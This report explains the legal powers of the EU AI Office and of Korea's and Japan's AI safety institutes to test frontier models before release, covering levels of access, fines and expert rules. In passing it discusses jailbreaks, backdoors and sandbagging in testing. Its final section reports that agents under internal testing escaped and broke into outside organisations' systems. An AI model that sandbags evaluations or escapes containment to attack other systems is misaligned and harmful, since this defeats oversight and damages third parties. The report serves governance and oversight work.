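# Legal authority for governments to test frontier AI models before release in the EU, Korea and Japan

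## What government testing before release involves

In pre-release testing, a body outside the company that built an AI model examines the model before the company makes it available to users. The United Kingdom set up a state body for this kind of work in 2023, and the European Union, Korea and Japan each founded an office or institute concerned with AI safety in 2024. The EU can order a developer to open its model to examination, while Korea and Japan depend on the developer's agreement or on models already public.

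Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks with software tools, whereas older systems did a single job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model or system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power. A boundary that moves as the best models improve suits research better than a statute, because developers need to know in advance whether a legal duty applies to them.

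Release means making a model available to users outside the developer, publicly or commercially. It can happen in stages, and a launch limited to selected users is a restricted release. In April 2026, for example, the American developer Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to 12 US technology companies and about 40 other organisations instead of opening it to the public, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

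### Why a government might test first

The main argument for testing before release is that some harms cannot be undone. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or tighten its filters, but it cannot take back a working attack on a hospital network that the model has already written for someone. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does, and then cannot withdraw the model because anyone may have a copy. The World Internet Conference recommends quick response and containment for urgent but local harms. For urgent harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends evaluating models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and the results can lead to stronger safeguards, limits on use or a postponed launch.

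Without outside testers, the company that expects to earn money from a model decides alone whether the model is safe enough to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "checking their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries. They add that developers who let outsiders in can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

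The outsider need not be a government, and Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight. They argue that private firms can pay higher salaries and grow faster, and that spreading the authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. They also cite polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to direct government testing. These arguments are serious, but they are weaker when a test depends on secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, which a state may hold and will not readily share with an auditing firm.

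### Levels of access

What a test can find depends on how much access the developer gives the tester. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, used terms from software security: black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds limited access to the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives full access to them. They added "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code and data about how the developer made and deployed the system. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it as grey-box, so it is safer to state what the tester receives than to rely on the labels.

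Testers with the most limited access can do only what every customer can, which is to send questions through a chat window or a programming interface and read the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit and notes the advantage that the results are faithful to how the system behaves in use. But a tester who asks for help with a nerve agent and receives a refusal has learned only that the model refused that wording, not whether it could have answered. Casper and colleagues also argue that questioning alone is unreliable for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round the safeguards) or backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), because there are far too many possible inputs to cover. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

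Testers then repeat the same questioning with the safeguards switched off. Models usually have two kinds of safeguard. Training teaches the model to decline certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen its inputs and outputs. For a test, the developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse, and can disable the classifiers. The tester then gets much closer to the upper limit of what the model can do. Comparing the results with those from the ordinary version indicates how much protection the safeguards provide. Safeguards can fail, and Charnock and colleagues note that results taken with them on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

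A tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on examples the tester chooses, and then question it again. This may reveal abilities that ordinary prompts never brought out, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Fine-tuning matters most for models that users will be able to fine-tune themselves, including every model with published weights, because some later user will do the same.

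Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers often hide this text from customers. Testers who can read it can sometimes tell whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it, is refusing, or is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. The text can also contain signs of dangerous planning that do not appear in the final answer. This evidence is reliable only to the extent that the written steps match the process that produced the answer, and testers cannot assume that they do.

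Source code is the program text with which the developer trains and runs the model, and the EU's AI Act names it among the means of access that the Commission may request. Casper and colleagues group it with training data, documentation and the results of internal tests, all of which help a tester trace a fault to a decision the developer made and aim further tests at likely weak points. However, code alone does not show how capable a model is, because the model's abilities lie in its weights. Google went further when lobbying on the draft Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

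With access to the weights, a tester can observe the model's internal values as it works on a prompt and compute which small changes would make a given answer more likely, which guides the search for jailbreaks. Testers can also look inside the model for signs of dishonesty or of knowledge it does not display. According to Charnock and colleagues, such methods have uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning missed. But the evidence comes from openly published models, and as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model. Developers have reason to be reluctant to share the weights, because anyone who copies them has the product. One solution is an interface that lets testers run any computation on the weights without being able to copy them.

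The deepest access extends to the developer's own infrastructure. Brundage and colleagues list system logs, the tools staff use to monitor a model in use, records of computing time, and interviews with employees. These can answer questions that studying the model alone cannot. A tester can check whether a documented filter is actually running, or compare the computing power a company has declared with the amount in its logs, which may reveal an undeclared training run. This access also covers models that the company uses internally but has not released, which can also do harm.

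Deeper testing creates risks and extra work for the developer. Testers may leak trade secrets or the details of a weakness, those who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and the developer's staff must supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, work on the developer's premises and tightly limited accounts can contain most of these problems. Time also limits testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues report that testers given three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat those that failed.

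### A duty to test, a right to test, and approval

A law can require a developer to test its own model, give a government body the right to test it, or forbid its release until an authority approves it. A country can adopt any of these measures without the others, though people often group them together as "mandatory testing".

Suppose a company develops a model called Heron in a country where the only AI law requires developers to assess serious risks and keep a record. The company tests Heron and finds that it can locate flaws in banking software. It adds a filter, records the result and schedules the release. Before the release, the national safety institute asks for a version without the filter, and the company declines. The company has broken no law, because it did the testing the law required. The institute has no enforceable right to the unfiltered version, and the release doesn't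 need government approval. The government can examine only the public version of Heron and, if it gets access, the company's own record.

Suppose the country gives its institute a right to test, backed by fines. The company must then hand over the version without the filter. But it can still release Heron on Monday, even if the institute is only halfway through its work, because a right to test a model does not include the power to delay its release. And if the right applies only to models already on the market, the institute cannot use it until Monday, after the decision it hoped to inform has been made.

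Under an approval requirement, a company cannot release a model until the authority authorises it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines such a rule. Regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the deployment of a potentially high-risk model. If the results fell short, they could require more tests, more safeguards or further training. However, approval need not involve government testing, because a regulator could base its decision on the company's own documents.

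### Compelled and voluntary access

Access is compelled when a developer must grant it on a lawful demand or face a penalty. Voluntary access rests on an agreement, and the developer may refuse, limit or withdraw it. Britain's experience in 2026 shows both the benefit and the weakness of agreements. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, when Germany's cybersecurity agency had only held talks with Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving UK AISI access. Later that month, Politico's unnamed sources said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published.

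The depth of access depends little on whether it is legally required. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily given UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safeguard classifiers and lists of known vulnerabilities. A legal right only to query a model would give testers less access than this.

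### The AI Office and the Korean and Japanese institutes

The EU's AI Office is a regulator that the European Commission (2024) established within its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology by a decision of 24 January 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. Developers who do not comply face fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described these powers shortly before they took effect.

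Korea's AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) opened in November 2024 in Pangyo, south of Seoul, as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research body. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", The Asia Business Daily reported in *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides Korea AISI's legal basis, according to the OECD's entry on the *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

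Of the three bodies, Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has worked on AI safety evaluation the longest, though it may not have been founded first. The economy ministry's release *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024) announced its start on 14 February 2024, with the task of examining methods for evaluating AI safety. It sits within the Information-technology Promotion Agency and is not a regulator. Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) show that twelve ministries and five other organisations take part in its work, and that a council led by the Cabinet Office reviews policy matters.

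In all three jurisdictions, the first question is whether the law applies to a model before release or only afterwards. Where the government needs the developer's consent to access a model, it also matters whether testing is early and thorough enough to inform the decision to release it.

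## The EU's power to demand access to a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out the AI Office's powers over the developers of general-purpose models, whom it calls "providers". The Act leaves much of the procedure open, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills it in. The Commission consulted on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026 and adopted the final text on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Other parts of the Act determine whether the office can use its powers before a model reaches the EU market.

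### From questions to an access decision

Since August 2025 the office has met developers to discuss how they assess and reduce the risks of their models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office regards these "technical compliance dialogues" as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if they are not sufficient. Starting with dialogue is the office's policy, and the Act does not require it to do so before making a formal demand.

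The formal route usually begins with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation the Act requires developers to draw up and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. Christoph lists technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyer may answer, but the developer remains responsible for the answer.

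Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises more trust to developers that sign the Code of Practice and tells others to expect more of these requests, and more detailed ones. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments on how to meet the Act's duties. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, and Meta is the most prominent exception.

The office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting information, and again before demanding access to a model. Before an access demand, the dialogue covers the developer's internal tests, safeguards and other measures against serious risks. The office may conclude from the answers that it does not need access, or use them to decide which tests are worth running. BSA (2026), a software industry trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the regulation to require the dialogue before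 every access demand, but the Commission left it optional. A compulsory dialogue might have spared both sides some unnecessary evaluations, but it would also have given reluctant developers a way to delay evaluations.

The office must consult the AI Board, where each member state has a representative, before evaluating a model, but it does not need the Board's agreement. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page allows an evaluation on either of two grounds, compliance or systemic risk. On the compliance ground, the office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its developer is meeting the Act's obligations, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.

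The risk ground allows the office to investigate systemic risks at Union level, which are roughly the large-scale harms that only very capable models could cause. It covers only general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

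CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a submission from a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, argued that access to a model should be a last resort. That fits the compliance ground, where the office must first find the documents insufficient. It fits the risk ground less well, because Article 92 does not require the office to ask for documents before it investigates a systemic risk.

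The Act names one event that may prompt a risk investigation, a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel that advises the office. The Commission appointed the panel, which has up to 60 independent experts, on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. When the Commission published the panel's rules, Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that members serve renewable two-year terms, during which they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one.

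The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. It can also do so if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* sets out. The rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of members to support the alert and the panel to give reasons. The office may then use its powers but does not have to. It can also investigate a systemic risk without an alert, since Article 92 mentions alerts only as a particular case. Still, the office would find it awkward to do nothing once 31 or more independent experts had put a reasoned warning on record.

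Once the Commission has established a ground, it adopts a decision requesting access. The Act calls this a request, but the developer must comply. The decision must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusal. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. It may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model answers) and throughput (how many queries the model can handle in a given time). An evaluation can run to thousands of queries, so a developer could use up much of the testers' time by supplying a very slow connection, without refusing anything.

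AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained that the draft gave a developer no way to contest the terms of access before it had to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The adopted text also creates no special appeal. A developer can give reasons and ask for a later deadline. It can also challenge the decision in the EU courts under the general treaty rules, but this does not suspend the decision unless the court orders it.

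According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can require the developer, after the evaluation, to meet its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk that the evaluation revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software can query a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation gives a much more specific list, which is not exhaustive. The European Commission may ask for internal access, source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and modify the state of the system while testers interact with the model. Access may extend to every level open to the developer's own employees.

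The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. This duty could be very important when the office evaluates models that have safeguards. If the office wanted to measure what the fictional model Heron can do to banking software, the filter its maker declined to remove would presumably count as such a constraint.

The adopted regulation mentions neither versions without safeguards nor the version prepared for users, so it does not expressly settle whether the Commission can demand access to both. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, had asked the Commission to state that access covers both. Uuk heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. If the developer's staff already use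 an unfiltered version, the clause on employees' access should cover it. If no such version exists, it is less clear that the Commission can order the developer to make one. Removing a separate filter is fairly simple, but producing a model that never learned to refuse requires different training, and a developer could argue that the result is no longer "the general-purpose AI model concerned".

Hosting also complicates access, because a developer cannot open servers that belong to somebody else. Many developers sell their models through cloud companies, and a model with published weights may run on thousands of machines unknown to its developer. BSA asked the Commission to limit access to infrastructure that the developer owns or controls, and to deal directly with the hosting company where it needed more. The Commission did not make that distinction in the final text, which still covers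 "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. It will therefore have to word its decisions to allow for servers the developer does not control, or obtain the host's cooperation.

The regulation also does not set how long an evaluation lasts. The deadline in the access decision is for the developer to provide access. Uuk had recommended evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk, with longer ones for models with systemic risk and a right to extend them. The Commission can presumably set the duration in the conditions of each decision. That could give its testers far more time than the few days voluntary testers have sometimes had, but they have no guaranteed minimum.

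The Commission also does not have to publish the results. Uuk had proposed public summaries with trade secrets removed, so that journalists, researchers and the European Parliament could judge how the office uses its powers. The adopted regulation has detailed rules on confidentiality but none on reporting an evaluation's findings.

### Weights, logs and trade secrets

Developers' associations objected strongly to handing over weights. BSA called them core proprietary assets and a target for hostile states and organised crime, citing a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that listed 38 ways of attacking them. It argued that governments otherwise expect developers to guard weights closely, and that an EU demand would encourage similar demands from countries with weaker security or courts. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model and put it to new uses, which goes beyond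 what a regulator needs. BSA added that the Code of Practice does not require developers to give evaluators the weights. The Code permits testing through an API, on the developer's premises or on secure hardware, which BSA considered fully sufficient.

Uuk took the opposite view, that testing through an API alone cannot detect some systemic risks. He cited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which in April 2025 described its preliminary tests of OpenAI's o3 model as "not robust to sandbagging by the model". The example does not fully support his view. By his own account, the testers could not rule out deliberate underperformance because they could not see the model's internal reasoning, and a developer can show them that reasoning without opening the weights. Charnock and colleagues found that, in openly published models, methods that look inside the model uncovered dangerous capabilities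 that questioning had missed. This is better evidence for Uuk's position, and it also counts against BSA's claim that an API is enough.

Testers can work with the weights inside the developer's systems without receiving a copy, much as BSA suggests, which narrows the dispute. The European Commission kept weights on the list but must set the conditions of access in each decision. It can therefore choose this arrangement, though the regulation does not require it to.

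BSA asked the Commission to remove source code from the list because rivals might learn a company's secrets. But the Act itself names source code, and an implementing regulation cannot remove a power that the Act confers.

The associations had more success in narrowing the overall scope of access. CCIA Europe called access under the draft unlimited and disproportionate, and BSA complained that the draft had no test linking the extent of access to the purpose of the evaluation. The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is a weaker standard than necessity. However, as CCIA Europe pointed out, Article 78 of the Act already limits the office to data that is strictly necessary for exercising its powers, and that limit applies whatever the regulation says.

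BSA also wanted to delete the word "modify" from the power to inspect and modify the system's state. It argued that Article 92 provides for evaluation and that "modify" might let officials change how a live model behaves. The European Commission kept the word. The power to modify is technically useful because researchers often learn what an internal value does by changing it and seeing how the answer changes. The sensible precaution is to work on a separate test copy, which a decision on access could specify.

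The argument over logs, the records a computer system keeps of who used it and what they did, was sharper. The March draft, as quoted by PPC Land, allowed the Commission to make a developer "disable and remove" any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk welcomed this, because a developer that watches the tests could adjust the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe replied that the law requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect those models against cyberattack, and that they need logs to do it. BSA objected that without logs a company could not check whether officials had used its code and weights only for the stated purpose, and proposed a logging protocol agreed by both sides.

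Both concerns are sound. A test loses much of its value once the developer knows the questions. But a developer that keeps no record would struggle to tell an official tester from an intruder who had stolen the tester's password. In the final text, the European Commission dropped "and remove" but kept the power to have logging disabled, still only where necessary. That limit leaves room for a compromise close to BSA's, such as letting the developer record which account connected and how much data left the system, but not the questions and answers. Whether developers get such terms will depend on the Commission's decision in each case.

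The European Commission may receive some information continuously through an API. CCIA Europe feared that the Commission would impose insecure or burdensome methods for this without listening to developers. The final regulation makes a small concession to companies by adding that the Commission may first invite the developer to propose alternatives, though the Commission still decides on the methods and duration.

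### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can have independent experts do the testing, and it will probably need to. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of outside evaluators qualified to test frontier models as even smaller. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

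The European Commission can appoint an expert in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria, and keep a standing list of those who qualify. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can use one of the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments from the panel, arguing that the panel's job under the Act is to warn and advise, not to evaluate models. But Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. CCIA Europe's objection about impartiality is stronger. A scientist who voted for an alert about a model might later test the same model and be slow to conclude that the alert was a false alarm, and the regulation does not rule this out.

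Experts must be independent of AI developers. To assess this independence, the European Commission considers any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. The last factor seems to respond to a warning from CCIA Europe that an expert who tested several competitors' models might leak trade secrets from one to another. The regulation does not forbid repeat appointments.

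Uuk thought the draft was too lax on conflicts of interest. He noted that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations of interests going back five years. The draft did not require AI experts to declare their interests, but the final version does. He also proposed banning experts from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after their appointment. The final version has no equivalent ban, so an expert may be tempted to go easy on a future employer.

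Stricter rules would exclude some qualified evaluators, because the field is young and many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a company that builds them. Uuk therefore suggested admitting evaluators straight from industry until 2 August 2028, provided they cut their current ties, and applying tighter rules on past employment only after that date. The Commission chose a flexible test instead of fixed periods of exclusion. This lets it hire former employees of frontier developers if it trusts them, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether it was right to do so.

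Experts must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential. They also have the same duty of professional secrecy as EU officials and the cybersecurity duties that Article 78 of the Act imposes on public authorities. CCIA Europe complained that the draft only required the European Commission to "take into account" whether an expert had security procedures. The Commission must now also assess those procedures before appointing an expert, who must maintain them throughout the appointment. CCIA Europe had also asked for a strict duty to delete data when an expert's contract ends, but the rules on experts contain no separate provision for that.

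The final text lets a developer object to an expert. CCIA Europe had found no formal way to do this in the draft. A developer may know things that the European Commission does not, such as an expert's links to a competitor or a past lawsuit. It can submit reasoned observations if it believes that an expert lacks the expertise, independence or objectivity that the Act requires. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this, but it does not have to. (The clause refers to the wrong paragraph for these observations, but its meaning is clear.) Doubt about an expert's neutrality is not enough, and the regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection.

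### From refusal to a fine

If a developer refuses access, the Commission can open proceedings that may end in a fine. It can use its other powers without opening proceedings first, and in urgent cases it can also order interim measures before proceedings open. Before fining the developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to respond.

The developer has at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft. CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain evidence. BSA argued that disputes about a model's design may be hard to settle on paper. It asked for a right to an oral hearing and an independent official to oversee the procedure, both of which exist in EU competition law, but the European Commission adopted neither.

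After receiving the preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the European Commission's file. The file may contain other companies' secrets, such as those of a customer that complained about the model. The Commission therefore gives the developer the documents mentioned in the findings with confidential passages blacked out. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts engaged by the developer can normally read the whole file unredacted, but they may not pass on what they read. If they join the developer or one of its competitors during the investigation or within three years after it ends, they must tell the Commission.

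CCIA Europe was concerned that the Commission itself decides which confidentiality claims to accept, and that a company has only one week to object before the Commission discloses a disputed document. The one-week limit remains in the final text. If the company objects in time, the Commission may still order disclosure, but it must give reasons and wait at least another week.

The European Commission can reopen a case it has closed if, for example, it relied on misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The draft allowed it to reopen proceedings "at any time", but those words have been removed. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. A request for access, or even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. CCIA Europe wanted such steps only to pause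 the period.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For one with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that point the maximum is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* takes turnover to mean that of the whole corporate group, so a small developer with a large parent company could face a very large fine.

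Article 101 lists refusing access and withholding information under the 3% ceiling, together with other breaches of the rules for general-purpose models, and Freshfields reads it the same way. Christoph instead gives a lower ceiling for these two offences, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, under which the larger developer would risk €200 million rather than €600 million.

These sums are maximums. The European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take account of the developer's commitments, including those in a code of practice. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

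If a developer pays the fine and still refuses access, the testers have nothing to test. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not empower the Commission to enter a developer's premises or copy the weights, which may in any case be on servers outside the EU. The larger developer in the example takes in €600 million in about eleven days, and it might rather lose that sum than expose a serious fault or a valuable secret. By the time the Commission has prepared its findings, waited at least three weeks for the reply and reached a decision, the developer may also have a newer model on sale.

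EU law can put pressure on a company that keeps refusing through periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as the company holds out. The EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act both provide for them. Article 101 and the implementing regulation mention them too, but neither sets out when the Commission may impose them, by what procedure or up to what amount. Uuk pointed out this gap in the draft, and the Commission did not close it. The Commission could presumably issue a second access decision and fine a second refusal, but it would have to repeat the findings and the hearing. Restricting the model's sale in the EU may deter a developer more than any fine, but if the developer still refused access, the office would be unable to test the model.

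## Whether the EU power reaches a model before release

Article 92 lets the AI Office demand access to a general-purpose AI model, but it does not state how early in the model's development the office can do so. This became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing internally reached the open internet and broke into the systems of several outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the AI Act applies at all to a model that escapes from a test.

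### The requests for information

Both companies briefed the Commission before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An official said at the end of July that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

The Commission did so within a month. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. A legal briefing on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late, since they had already been reported by then. The briefing may have taken its date from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, published that weekend.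 Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions the post and reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September.

On safety and security, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models, whether they have independent outsiders evaluate them, and how they monitor use after launch. It sent questions about copyright to companies that had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires. Virkkunen said about ten companies were asked about safety and about twenty about copyright, according to the Polish report TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* both give more than 30 for copyright alone. Virkkunen's figures are more likely to be right, because the Commission's spokesman, Thomas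 Regnier, gave more than 30 as the total for safety and copyright combined.

TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reported that Regnier at first declined to name the recipients because these were "simple requests for information". Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. She also said that the Commission had enclosed guidance on carrying out an external evaluation. In a Reuters interview on 9 October, carried in Anews' *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (2026), she said that regulators were advising companies on how much time to allow for evaluation. The Commission was thus using questions about past conduct to influence how companies test their next models, without claiming a right to test those models itself.

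In mid-October several outlets reported the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as if they were new, but these were probably the August letters. In a speech in Dublin, Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, which were also the subjects in August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, says the office wrote to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Italian site Punto Informatico says the office acted on the advice of its scientific panel. That order is impossible if the letters went out in August, because the panel's special meeting on loss of control took place on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

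On the day of that meeting, Virkkunen said she was still assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no infringement or penalty when Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reviewed the case. The letters also did not settle how far the Act reaches. Both companies already sell models in the EU, so the Commission can question them about their general practices, and they can answer without conceding that the Act covers a model still being tested.

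### What the Act leaves out

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any "research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they are on the market or in service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) has a matching exception for models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The definition may matter more for access, because the office's power under Article 92 to evaluate general-purpose AI models does not cover models outside the definition.

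Placing on the market means supplying a model for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, relied on these provisions when he told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," according to Bot Mutiny. He thinks the legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

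The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this kind of testing narrowly, as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For example, a developer that lets a recruitment agency try out a program for sorting job applications is testing in real-world conditions. An AI agent's unplanned escape into another company's servers doesn't fit the definition, even though the agent is operating in real conditions.

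The Commission could argue that the rules should not treat an accident more leniently than a planned trial. If a developer loses the exclusion by carefully testing a product on real people, it should not keep the exclusion when it loses control of a model. This is a reasonable argument about the purpose of the rule, but it is not enough to give the office access. The definition in Article 3(63) has no exception for real-world testing, and losing the exclusion does not give a developer the duties of a company that has placed a model on the market.

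### Duties that begin during development

Other parts of the Act imply that the Commission is involved earlier. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold for the systemic-risk class or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, explain that companies reserve computing power long before a large training run, so they can tell in advance that the run will pass 10^25 operations. The Commission therefore expects developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The maker of the fictional Heron might have to notify the Commission months before a working version exists.

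The early notification duty is hard to reconcile with Article 3(63), because a developer has nothing to notify if a model in development is not yet a general-purpose AI model. A court would try to give both provisions some effect, most simply by treating notification as a special duty that applies early, while the other duties apply only once the model is placed on the market. But the early duty can also support the view that the legislators wanted the Commission to supervise the most capable models from the start. Article 55 supports this view too, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

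The Commission takes the second view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The phrase follows the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which do not bind the courts.

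The same guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, which may prove more useful to the office than the general claim about the life cycle. Suppose Heron is already on sale in the EU, and its maker trains it further into a stronger version, Heron 2. On the Commission's view, Heron 2 is a later stage of a model already on the market, so neither exclusion applies and the office can demand access to it before its launch. If the company starts again with a new pre-training run, it is developing a new model and can rely on the exclusions. A developer that wanted to keep the office out would therefore have a reason to stress how new its model is.

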